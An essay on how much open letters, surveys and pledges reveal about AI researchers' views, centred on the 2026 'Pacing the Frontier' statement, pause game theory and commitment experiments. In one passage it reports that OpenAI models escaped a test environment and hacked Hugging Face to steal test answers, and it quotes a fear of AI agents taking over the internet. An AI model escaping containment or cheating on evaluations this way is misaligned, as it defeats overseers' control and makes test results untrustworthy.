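For a letter sent by invitation, the most useful denominator is the number of people invited. Getting 1,300 signatures would be remarkable if the organisers had asked 1,500 experts, but not if they had asked 20,000. Organisers can easily count refusals, and readers would learn more from that figure than from another hundred names, though publishing it would often be embarrassing. Letters from employees are easier to judge, because companies know how many people they employ. CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026) puts the number of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* at over 1,000, and an outsider could in principle work out what share of frontier AI staff they represent.

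### Invited names and open lists

The Pause letter had two groups of signatories. Weeks before publication, the Future of Life Institute personally approached researchers and people in the industry, and hundreds signed. After publication anyone could add a name, and more than 50,000 people did so within two months. The early signatures are some evidence of expert opinion, because the institute chose whom to ask. The later ones mainly show how widely the news had spread. Citing the 50,000 as if they were experts would be a mistake, and citing only the experts leaves out that the institute had picked them.

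Because sign-up was open, the list also included people who had never signed. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* cites a Vice report that several signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Meta's Yann LeCun. The institute then began verifying each new signatory.

The fake LeCun signature was more harmful than the fake Xi one. Hardly anyone would believe that Xi had signed an American non-profit's letter, but a leading AI researcher might plausibly have done so, and LeCun in fact thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. Readers had some chance of noticing a fake signature from someone so famous, but would have had almost none with an obscure lecturer's, so a few exposed fakes cast doubt on thousands of names that nobody would look up.

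Verification solves only part of this problem. It can establish that a person exists and signed the letter, but not that they had read it. The anonymous signer who admitted to not finishing the letter would have passed any identity check.

### What surveys add

A survey also records the people who disagree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes two polls that asked people whether they agreed with the extinction statement, word for word. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. An organiser at Harvard could have published an impressive list of the 110 or so students who wanted the risk of extinction to be a global priority, and readers would not have learned that about 160 others did not agree.

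Surveys of experts reveal combinations of views that a letter would hide. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be real and still be exaggerated. But a letter of concern could have collected signatures from three quarters of this group, or a letter against alarmism from over two fifths, and some people could have signed both in good conscience.

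Field's sample is small and not very representative. Of the 1,090 people who received the survey, 10% responded. Most recipients had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but about 20 were Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. That last group made up less than a tenth of the sample, so it can't have produced the 77% on its own.

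O'Donovan and colleagues ran a far larger survey, emailing 99,516 randomly chosen authors in June and July 2024 and analysing 4,260 responses. Their published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire; the responses they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they emailed. Of the 4,260 respondents, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Asked for their biggest worry about AI, 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation.

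Someone who knew the field only from its most famous letters would not have expected a figure as low as 3%. O'Donovan and colleagues see it as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy. But the question allowed only one worry, so the other 97% may include many people whose second worry was extinction. Another 4% fell into a separate category, "alignment and control", which covers whether AI will act on human values and stay under human control. Some of those answers may also concern extinction.

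Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues got very different results with a differently worded question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for probabilities. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for such forecasts treats researchers as if they could see the future and conceals how uncertain they are. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question gave similar results, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other.

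That answers the objection that one odd phrase produced the result, but it doesn't answer Thomas Dietterich's objection. Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions, thought many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective, and declined to take part. Some people stay out of surveys for the same reason that people don't sign letters, but a survey's readers know roughly how many are missing.

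Someone could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, for instance because extinction seems far off, but that ranking would be odd for anyone who took their own 10% very seriously. The two surveys may have reached different sorts of researchers, or many respondents may have written down a number without worrying much about it.

The word "catastrophic" is also ambiguous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is far less severe than the outcome described in the extinction statement. Some of the 77% in Field's survey may have had harm of that size in mind.

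All these figures may also be out of date. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers may have changed their minds since 2024, but not necessarily. Most of the signers who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec in 2023 already wanted AI development to slow down without being mainly worried about extinction, so a majority could favour slowing down even if only 3% named extinction as their greatest worry.

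### The case against scientific petitions

John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford and co-author of the survey about statistical significance, thinks scientists should not use petitions to settle scientific questions. Ioannidis (2020) argues in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* that the number of people who believe something doesn't make it true, and that large majorities of scientists have been wrong before. The signatories' credentials don't help much either, since a list of eminent virologists may contain nobody who understands the economics of a lockdown.

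He also thinks that petitions do damage. A letter is too short for the qualifications that good science needs, so it creates a false sense of certainty, and scientists with unpopular ideas may then keep quiet. If the confident claim later turns out to be wrong, people who distrust science will use the reversal against all of it. Junior researchers also come under pressure when a head of department invites the staff to sign. Even if the invitation is relaxed, refusing may be embarrassing because their careers depend on that person's goodwill. Signatories also hardly ever disclose conflicts of interest, though a journal would require it.

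The last objection fits the Pause letter well. PC Gamer notes that Elon Musk, its best-known signatory, had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, and that the Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. A reader would want to know this, though it doesn't make the letter wrong.

Junior employees could easily feel this pressure in companies too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and an employee there might have wondered whether anyone would notice if they didn't sign. In a company whose head opposed such a statement, employees would feel pressure not to sign, and the list would leave out some people who agreed with it. An anonymous survey avoids both problems.

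The objection about certainty is weaker for texts about what society should do. Ioannidis accepts petitions on ethical and social questions, has signed some, and calls them "a superb advocacy tool". The extinction statement mostly fits this category because it calls for a global priority, although it also assumes the risk is real. His argument matters more for the Superintelligence Statement, which would lift its prohibition only after "broad scientific consensus" on safety. Someone will be tempted to use a long list of signatures as proof of that consensus, and a rival group will probably respond with its own list.

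One piece of his evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. He writes that most signers of the *Nature* commentary had recently used the methods it condemned. This claim rests on a random sample of 100 signatories, of whom 62 had published a quantitative article in 2018. In the latest such article, 43 had used the phrase "statistical significance" or something like it, which is most of the 62 but not most of the sample. The articles also came out before the commentary, and people may sign a call for change because they have come to dislike their own habits.

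In reply to him, Sunetra Gupta, an Oxford epidemiologist who helped create the Great Barrington Declaration, told Times Higher Education that it had opened the door for scientists who had felt unable to speak because others dismissed their opinions as heretical. The same letter could embolden a professor in one department and silence a junior colleague in another. Gurdasani, on the other side of that dispute, agreed with Ioannidis that readers should judge letters by the quality of the evidence, not the number of names, but still thought it important to publicise a consensus where one exists.

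A signature is also a public commitment. Colleagues, employers and journalists can quote the letter back to a signer for years, and the signer then has to defend it or admit to a change of mind. People who answer an anonymous survey take no such risk. A government may therefore learn more about who will stand by a policy from a thousand signatures than from ten thousand anonymous answers. The signer who admitted to not having read the whole Pause letter was willing to sign it publicly, but wanted anonymity for the admission.

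How much a signature shows depends on what the signer could lose by signing. A retired professor has little to lose by criticising the AI industry, while an employee who asks the government to slow their employer's work may have a lot to lose, though less if the chief executive has also signed. The text matters too, because critics can hold a signer to a specific demand much more easily than to a vague one.

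## How public statements help people act together

A published list of names can change what people do without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten engineers at an AI company all think a planned launch is unsafe, and each would say so at a meeting if they were sure three colleagues would support them. None of them knows what the others think, so nobody speaks. If somebody then posts an objection that all ten have signed, each engineer knows they have enough support to speak at the next meeting.

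### Common knowledge and hidden views

Telling each engineer privately would help much less. If each got a blind copy of an email reporting that all ten objected, each would know this but not whether the others had received the email. An engineer who expects the others to stay silent will probably stay silent too. Making all ten addresses visible would remove most of this doubt and bring the fact close to common knowledge, because each engineer could see that the others knew it too.

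In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies help people coordinate because everyone present can see that everyone else is watching. He explained some advertising the same way. The Macintosh, which Apple introduced during the 1984 Super Bowl, was a new kind of computer, so it would be worth more to each buyer if many others bought it. Viewers learned that the machine existed and that millions of other possible buyers had just learned about it too.

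The Center for AI Safety had the same aim for the extinction statement. In the introduction, the center wrote that people could find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* for a similar reason. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate.

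People may also misreport what they want because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). If many people do this at once, each sees a public that appears content and concludes that few others would join them in dissent. Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents. A list of signatories can correct this mistake, but it can also make support look greater than it is if people sign because their boss did.

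Some evidence suggests that even close observers learned something new from the July 2026 statement. Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement was strong evidence of more support than people had thought. The same post reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had become more optimistic and, largely in response to the statement, published new probabilities for how the future might go. Both had followed the companies for years, but they also wanted the statement to succeed, so they may have been quick to see good news in it.

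### How one missing person can stop a crowd

In his 1978 article *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a crowd's behaviour can reveal little about its members' views. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts first, and the person with threshold 1 follows. Two people are now acting, which is enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all 100 have joined.

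If somebody with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still acts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others to act, so nobody follows. One person acts instead of 100, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter's example was a riot, and he pointed out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker.

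A field whose letter attracts few names may therefore be nearly as worried as one whose letter attracts thousands. Organisers can make a letter less likely to stall by collecting signatures privately and publishing them all at once. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, *Pacing the Frontier* appeared with 1,134 names, so employees who didn't want to be among the first to sign no longer had to be. By the next day Mowshowitz counted 1,224, an 8% increase. The increase would probably have been larger if thousands of colleagues had only been waiting for others to go first. Perhaps the organisers had already reached most of the people willing to sign, or the rest had reasons for holding back that more signatures wouldn't change.

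Among other simplifications, the model treats all signatures alike, but an OpenAI engineer probably cares more about the chief scientist's signature than about fifty from another company. It also covers only one kind of act, though someone who will sign a statement once a hundred others have signed may need much more than that before refusing to work on an AI model.

### Two games between AI companies

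A company deciding whether to pause has to think about its rivals in a similar way. Game theorists study such choices by giving each outcome a number for how much a player values it. Suppose two AI companies must each choose to pause or race, without knowing what the other will choose. Here are two versions of what a company might gain, using invented numbers. Only the numbers' order and relative size matter.

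| Outcome for a company | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies pause | 3 | 4 |
| It races while the other pauses | 4 | 3 |
| It pauses while the other races | 0 | 0 |
| Both companies race | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by pausing. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* from pausing and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 from racing. Racing is always ahead by one point, so even a public statement that raises *p* from 10% to 90% doesn't change the company's best choice.

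In the assurance game, a company would rather pause together than race alone, perhaps because it fears the technology or doubts that the lead would be worth much. If *p* is the chance that the other company pauses, the expected payoff is 4*p* from pausing and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 from racing, so pausing is better whenever *p* is above one half. When *p* is 40%, pausing is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, but when *p* is 60%, pausing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2. A statement that raises both companies' estimates of *p* from 40% to 60% could therefore turn a race into a pause without changing what either company wants.

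Even then, each company needs a reason to believe the other's announcement. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player who doesn't intend to cooperate also gains if the other player does. In the table, a company that is going to race gets 3 if its rival pauses and only 1 if it doesn't, so it too wants its rival to believe it will pause. An announcement of a pause is therefore weak evidence unless somebody can check it.

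A joint pause is harder to achieve with more companies. Suppose a pause pays off only if everyone joins, and a company has four rivals that will each pause with probability 80%, independently of one another. The chance that all four pause is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Pausing becomes the better choice only if each rival is at least about 84% likely to pause. A public statement by all of them could help, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

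According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, AI may be safer if all companies slow down together, but a company that slows alone risks defeat. This description fits an assurance game equally well, since pausing alone is the worst outcome in both games. The difference is that a company in a prisoner's dilemma would keep developing AI even if it knew that its rivals had stopped. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", which suggests an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same.

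Governments can turn one game into the other. A fine worth more than one point for racing would make pausing the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the rival did. Repeating the game can also help if each company can see what the other did last time and expects to need the other's cooperation again.

### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is a promise that takes effect only if enough others make or keep the same promise. American states have used one to try to change how the country elects presidents. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each member state promises to give its electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once the members together control a majority of electors. Until then, a state that has joined can keep awarding its electors as it did before.

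The same device would get Granovetter's stalled crowd moving. After the replacement, one person has threshold 0, two have threshold 2, and the rest have thresholds from 3 to 99. If the first three each promise to act on condition that the other two do, all three have their thresholds met. The person with threshold 3 then sees three people acting and joins, and the rest follow in turn until all 100 are acting.

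If an AI company pledges to pause only if its rival makes the same pledge, it avoids its worst outcome, which is pausing while the rival races. If both companies pledge, both pause. If only one does, both race and get a payoff of 1, as they would have without the pledge. Each company therefore loses nothing by pledging, even in the prisoner's dilemma, if the pledge is binding. Without enforcement, a company in the prisoner's dilemma would gain by making the pledge and then breaking it, because it values racing alone at 4 and a joint pause at 3. In the assurance game, it would lose by breaking the pledge, so it would mainly need to know that its rival had also pledged.

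Somebody must also decide what the condition means. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The article also points out that US antitrust law forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and that courts condemn some deals between competitors to limit output without considering their justification. A detailed agreement between AI companies about when to release products might look like such a deal, so the details that would make a pledge easier to trust would also increase the legal risk of signing it.

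### What the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. Nolan reports that the models reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a hacking test they were taking. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic had become the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause.

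The signers "request that the U.S. government support an international effort" to create the technical tools, and the rules for using them, "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They make the request because the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Governments and companies might then need more time, and the signers say the tools to get it do not exist.

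Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did four of the company's other co-founders: Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, along with Jasjeet Sekhon, who leads strategy at Google DeepMind, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement.

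Andrew Trask calculated the share of each company's staff who had signed by the evening of 28 July, using employee counts from LinkedIn. His figures, which Mowshowitz reproduces, are 546 of 5,567 people at Anthropic (9.8%), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google DeepMind (1.9%), or about 4% overall. LinkedIn's totals are rough and include many employees who do no research. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, of whom a much larger share signed. The list is therefore better evidence about the companies' research leaders than about their workforce. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the only conspicuous absence.

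Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Anthropic wrote that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that progress might eventually become so fast that the world would have to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The companies' involvement makes the statement look less like employees confronting their employers, but it also makes the statement more useful in an assurance game, because a rival needs to know what OpenAI will do more than what 350 of its staff want.

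The signers agreed on less than their shared signatures suggest. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because a plan would be better than a panic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what the tools should look like and hoped they would not become excessive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, who had attacked the Superintelligence Statement as unworkable before joining OpenAI, was proud to sign this one. Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to plan how to carry one out.

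### Can a company slow down alone?

The statement's central claim is that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web.

Sinofsky is right that a company can stop its own work. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. But a company that stops does not slow frontier development if its rivals carry on, and it may lose the customers and staff that give it influence. The outside experts Nolan spoke to thought the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed way to verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules at once. The claim therefore reasonably explains why one company's long pause would achieve little, but it does not excuse a company from short pauses after an accident.

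The economist Christian Catalini raised a different objection, asking why China would wait if the American companies paced themselves. The signers had asked for an international effort for this reason, but they offered no argument that China would join one. Other critics thought established companies were trying to keep competitors out, since new rules usually burden small firms more than large ones. On the day the statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", although his chief scientist had signed.

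Some people who share the signers' fears thought the text was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, called it decent by the standards of 2024 but still "softpedaling". He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop", and he admired the choice of "pace". Tim Fist, a policy researcher, noted that the statement does not specify any intervention or contain evidence that would convince lawmakers.

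A reader of the same post doubted that the signers were appealing to the right people. The reader argued that letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within days. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* made no threat, and they were asking a government that had shown little interest in sharing decisions about AI with other countries. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because they make it politically safer for officials to act.

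### Nine hours in September

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three other AI leaders responded the same day. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time, and an hour later Musk, whose company had been missing from the July statement, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

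This looks like a small version of Granovetter's crowd, since each man could see who had already spoken. But the four may instead have been reacting to the same events. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning, and members of Congress were demanding action on AI. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

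It is also hard to say how much the July statement contributed. Amodei borrowed its central phrase and linked to it, but he said he had been convinced by other things, namely that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of AI agents might do. He feared that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The statement may have made it easier for him to publish his view, and for his rivals to agree, without changing what any of them believed.

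Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuous access like that of employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step addresses Aumann's problem, because a company with evaluators inside its offices would find it harder to announce a slowdown and keep racing.

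ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Amodei thought that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. In effect, he was describing an assurance game between the companies and countries. But he thought American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because slowing further would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

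Critics doubted that the companies would act or that they should be the ones to choose the pace. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know it was a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season stunt. Altman, however, said that OpenAI needed neither a new law nor an antitrust exemption to address safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objected to leaving so much power with Amodei, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

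### The government's answer and the September paper

President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days. He told journalists in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), and he said that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he saw AI mainly as a contest with China. Congress was divided, and China was taking its own approach to AI rules.

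The companies also ran into the antitrust problem. They asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, but the administration treated this as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a 21 September lawsuit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Their leaders had publicly endorsed the same plan nine days earlier. The suit shows that plaintiffs can use public statements meant to reassure competitors as evidence, even though agreeing with a rival in public is not the same as making a deal.

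On 28 September, more than 20 researchers published a paper that supplied much of the argument missing from the July statement. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic and Dawn Song of Meta, who had all signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The researchers wrote in a personal capacity, and the paper came from a programme at the University of Cambridge (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026).

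The paper is about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do AI research build better successors and compress years of progress into months or less. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cites Anthropic's August 2026 report that AI was completing 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Because a company can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side, full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands. The paper also states that none of this is certain. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists shortages of computing power, slow training runs and diminishing returns among the possible obstacles to an intelligence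 explosion.

The paper warns that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. This would make racing alone more attractive. If the payoff from racing alone in the assurance game rose from 3 to 5, above the 4 points from a joint pause, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and statements of good intent would stop working. Companies that want to rely on mutual assurance therefore have a reason to arrange it early. The paper recommends agreements to pace progress if needed "without fear of falling behind", and developing the tools to verify them in advance. It also calls for auditors inside the companies, a limit on how fast capabilities grow, and the option to shut down dangerous experiments.

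The next day the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Audits could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but they don't slow AI development themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding.

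The July signers had asked the administration to build on existing work to monitor new models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finished a voluntary framework for testing such models in August but did not publish it. Unpublished rules may still influence the companies that receive them, but they do little to assure others that those companies are all following the same rules.

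By late November the White House had met a small part of the request for international work by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) applauds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company had already dropped an earlier promise to pause, which gave readers who knew of it some reason to doubt this one. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, the one step in the September plan that it had promised to take without waiting for anyone else.

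## Whether a pledge changes the conduct of the person who makes it

Experiments on whether people keep public promises mostly concern small personal acts, such as saving energy at home, turning up for volunteer shifts or reporting a die roll honestly. They can show that some kinds of promise work better than others, but not whether people would keep a promise that required them to leave a well-paid job or give up a lead in AI.

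### Why people keep promises that nobody enforces

Suppose an engineer announces that they will never help to automate AI research, and a year later a company offers to double their salary to do that. Accepting would make the engineer look inconsistent, which most people dislike. The announcement may also have changed how the engineer sees themselves, so that the job no longer seems like something they would do. Colleagues who remember the announcement might also blame them for taking the job.

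The idea that people want their actions to fit their self-image is old in social psychology. *Commitment consistency* (Isenberg and Brauer, 2022) traces it to Leon Festinger's *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957).

A promise made in private should have little effect if the engineer mainly fears blame, but it should work if promising changes the engineer's self-image. In that case, a public pledge should also keep working after everyone else has forgotten it.

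### Promises to save energy

In 1980, Michael Pallak and two colleagues published a study comparing public and private promises. According to CBSM's *Using Commitment to Reduce Energy Consumption in Iowa City*, the researchers visited homes for twenty minutes and explained ways to save energy. They told some households that their names would be publicised with the results, and asked others only for a private promise. A control group got no visit and made no promise.

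After a month, the households that expected publicity had cut their energy use by 10–20%, while the other two groups had made no significant saving. Both groups that pledged had received the same advice, so the advice alone can't explain the difference between them. This suggests that reputation mattered more than a private sense of duty. But the public group kept saving throughout the year that researchers monitored their meters, although they had expected the study to last only a month. They may have formed habits, or come to think of themselves as people who save energy.

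Later research broadly agrees that such promises work, at least for a while. *Commitment and Behavior Change* (Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of environmental studies and concluded that making a commitment changes behaviour in both the short and long term, especially compared with doing nothing. It could not identify the psychological process responsible.

Commitments also seem to work more often when combined with other measures, according to an earlier review of the same field in *Using Commitment to Improve Environmental Quality* (Lokhorst, 2009). The thesis includes an experiment with Dutch farmers, whose choices about land affect their income and so resemble professional decisions more than recycling does. Some farmers received advice tailored to their farm, others received the advice and also made a public commitment, and a control group did neither. The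 combination worked best, and those farmers spent more time on conservation and set aside more land for wildlife without a subsidy. However, the study relied on questionnaires and had no group that made a commitment without advice.

The largest review, *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019), is much less encouraging. It pooled 144 estimates from 83 studies of attempts that used neither money nor regulation to make households live in a more climate-friendly way. The attempts improved behaviour by 0.093 standard deviations while they lasted. This means a randomly chosen treated household would do better than an untreated one about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the attempts had no effect.

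Commitments had a much larger effect than this average, at 0.48 standard deviations, or about 63 times in 100. But that figure comes from only ten estimates covering 1,446 people, and Nisa and colleagues warn that self-selection inflates it, because a commitment study can include only people who agree to commit.

Comparing pledgers with ordinary households can mislead. Suppose 40 of every 100 households will cut their energy use by 10% this month whether or not they pledge, and the other 60 won't cut it at all. If those 40 pledge and the other 60 don't, the pledgers will cut their use by 10%, while a control group of ordinary households will cut theirs by an average of 4%. The pledge will appear to have saved six percentage points when it had no effect.

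Nisa and colleagues also found no evidence that improvements lasted once an intervention ended. They pooled every kind of intervention, from energy labels to smaller plates, so their result does not directly contradict what Lokhorst and colleagues found about commitments. It rests on 21 estimates, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a moderate lasting benefit or a smaller harm. The short-term effect of a pledge therefore looks real but probably smaller than 0.48, and whether it lasts is uncertain.

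### Clicking, typing and signing

Most people sign letters and pledges about AI online, where signing takes very little effort. *From slacktivism to activism* (Chou, Hsu and Hernon, 2020) cites a charity's online campaign that reached almost 6.4 million people but brought in only 30 donations. The researchers wanted to know whether a different way of signing would make people more likely to follow through.

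In their main experiment, volunteers at a university volunteer centre pledged at the start of a semester to attend their shifts on time and to stay until the semester ended. Some clicked a "Like" button, others typed their initials, and a third group typed their own initials and those of someone who had helped them become the person they were. According to the centre's records, 132 volunteers stayed on. Over the next three months, those who had clicked worked an average of 7.29 hours, those who had typed only their own initials 8.12 hours, and those who had typed both sets 9.09 hours. The third group therefore worked about 25% more than the first.

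The differences between groups were small compared with those between individuals, whose hours were typically within about five of the average. Everyone made some kind of pledge, so the experiment can't show whether a click was better than no pledge. It also doesn't test the effect of publicity, since volunteers gave only their initials.

In a smaller experiment, 93 students pledged to support behavioural research. The researchers then invited them to suggest ways to recruit study participants. Students who had pledged by signing their name with the cursor offered an average of 1.82 suggestions, compared with 0.77 for those who had clicked "Like". More than half of the students offered none.

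### Oaths against lying

Experiments on oaths usually give people a chance to earn money by lying, for instance about a die roll that nobody else can see. Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues, in *Committed Dishonesty*, found that oaths and pledges increased honesty by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. The average was 0.32 in published studies but 0.08 in unpublished ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Journals may have preferred studies in which oaths worked. The later experiments in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found an effect of 0.13, and in one of them the oath made people less honest.

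Two other findings in the older review would matter to someone who had signed a pledge and worked for an AI company. People who felt committed to other individuals lied more, and competition seemed to increase lying even among people who had taken an oath. Both findings are uncertain, because commitment to another person had no effect in the later experiments and few of the studies in the review included competition.

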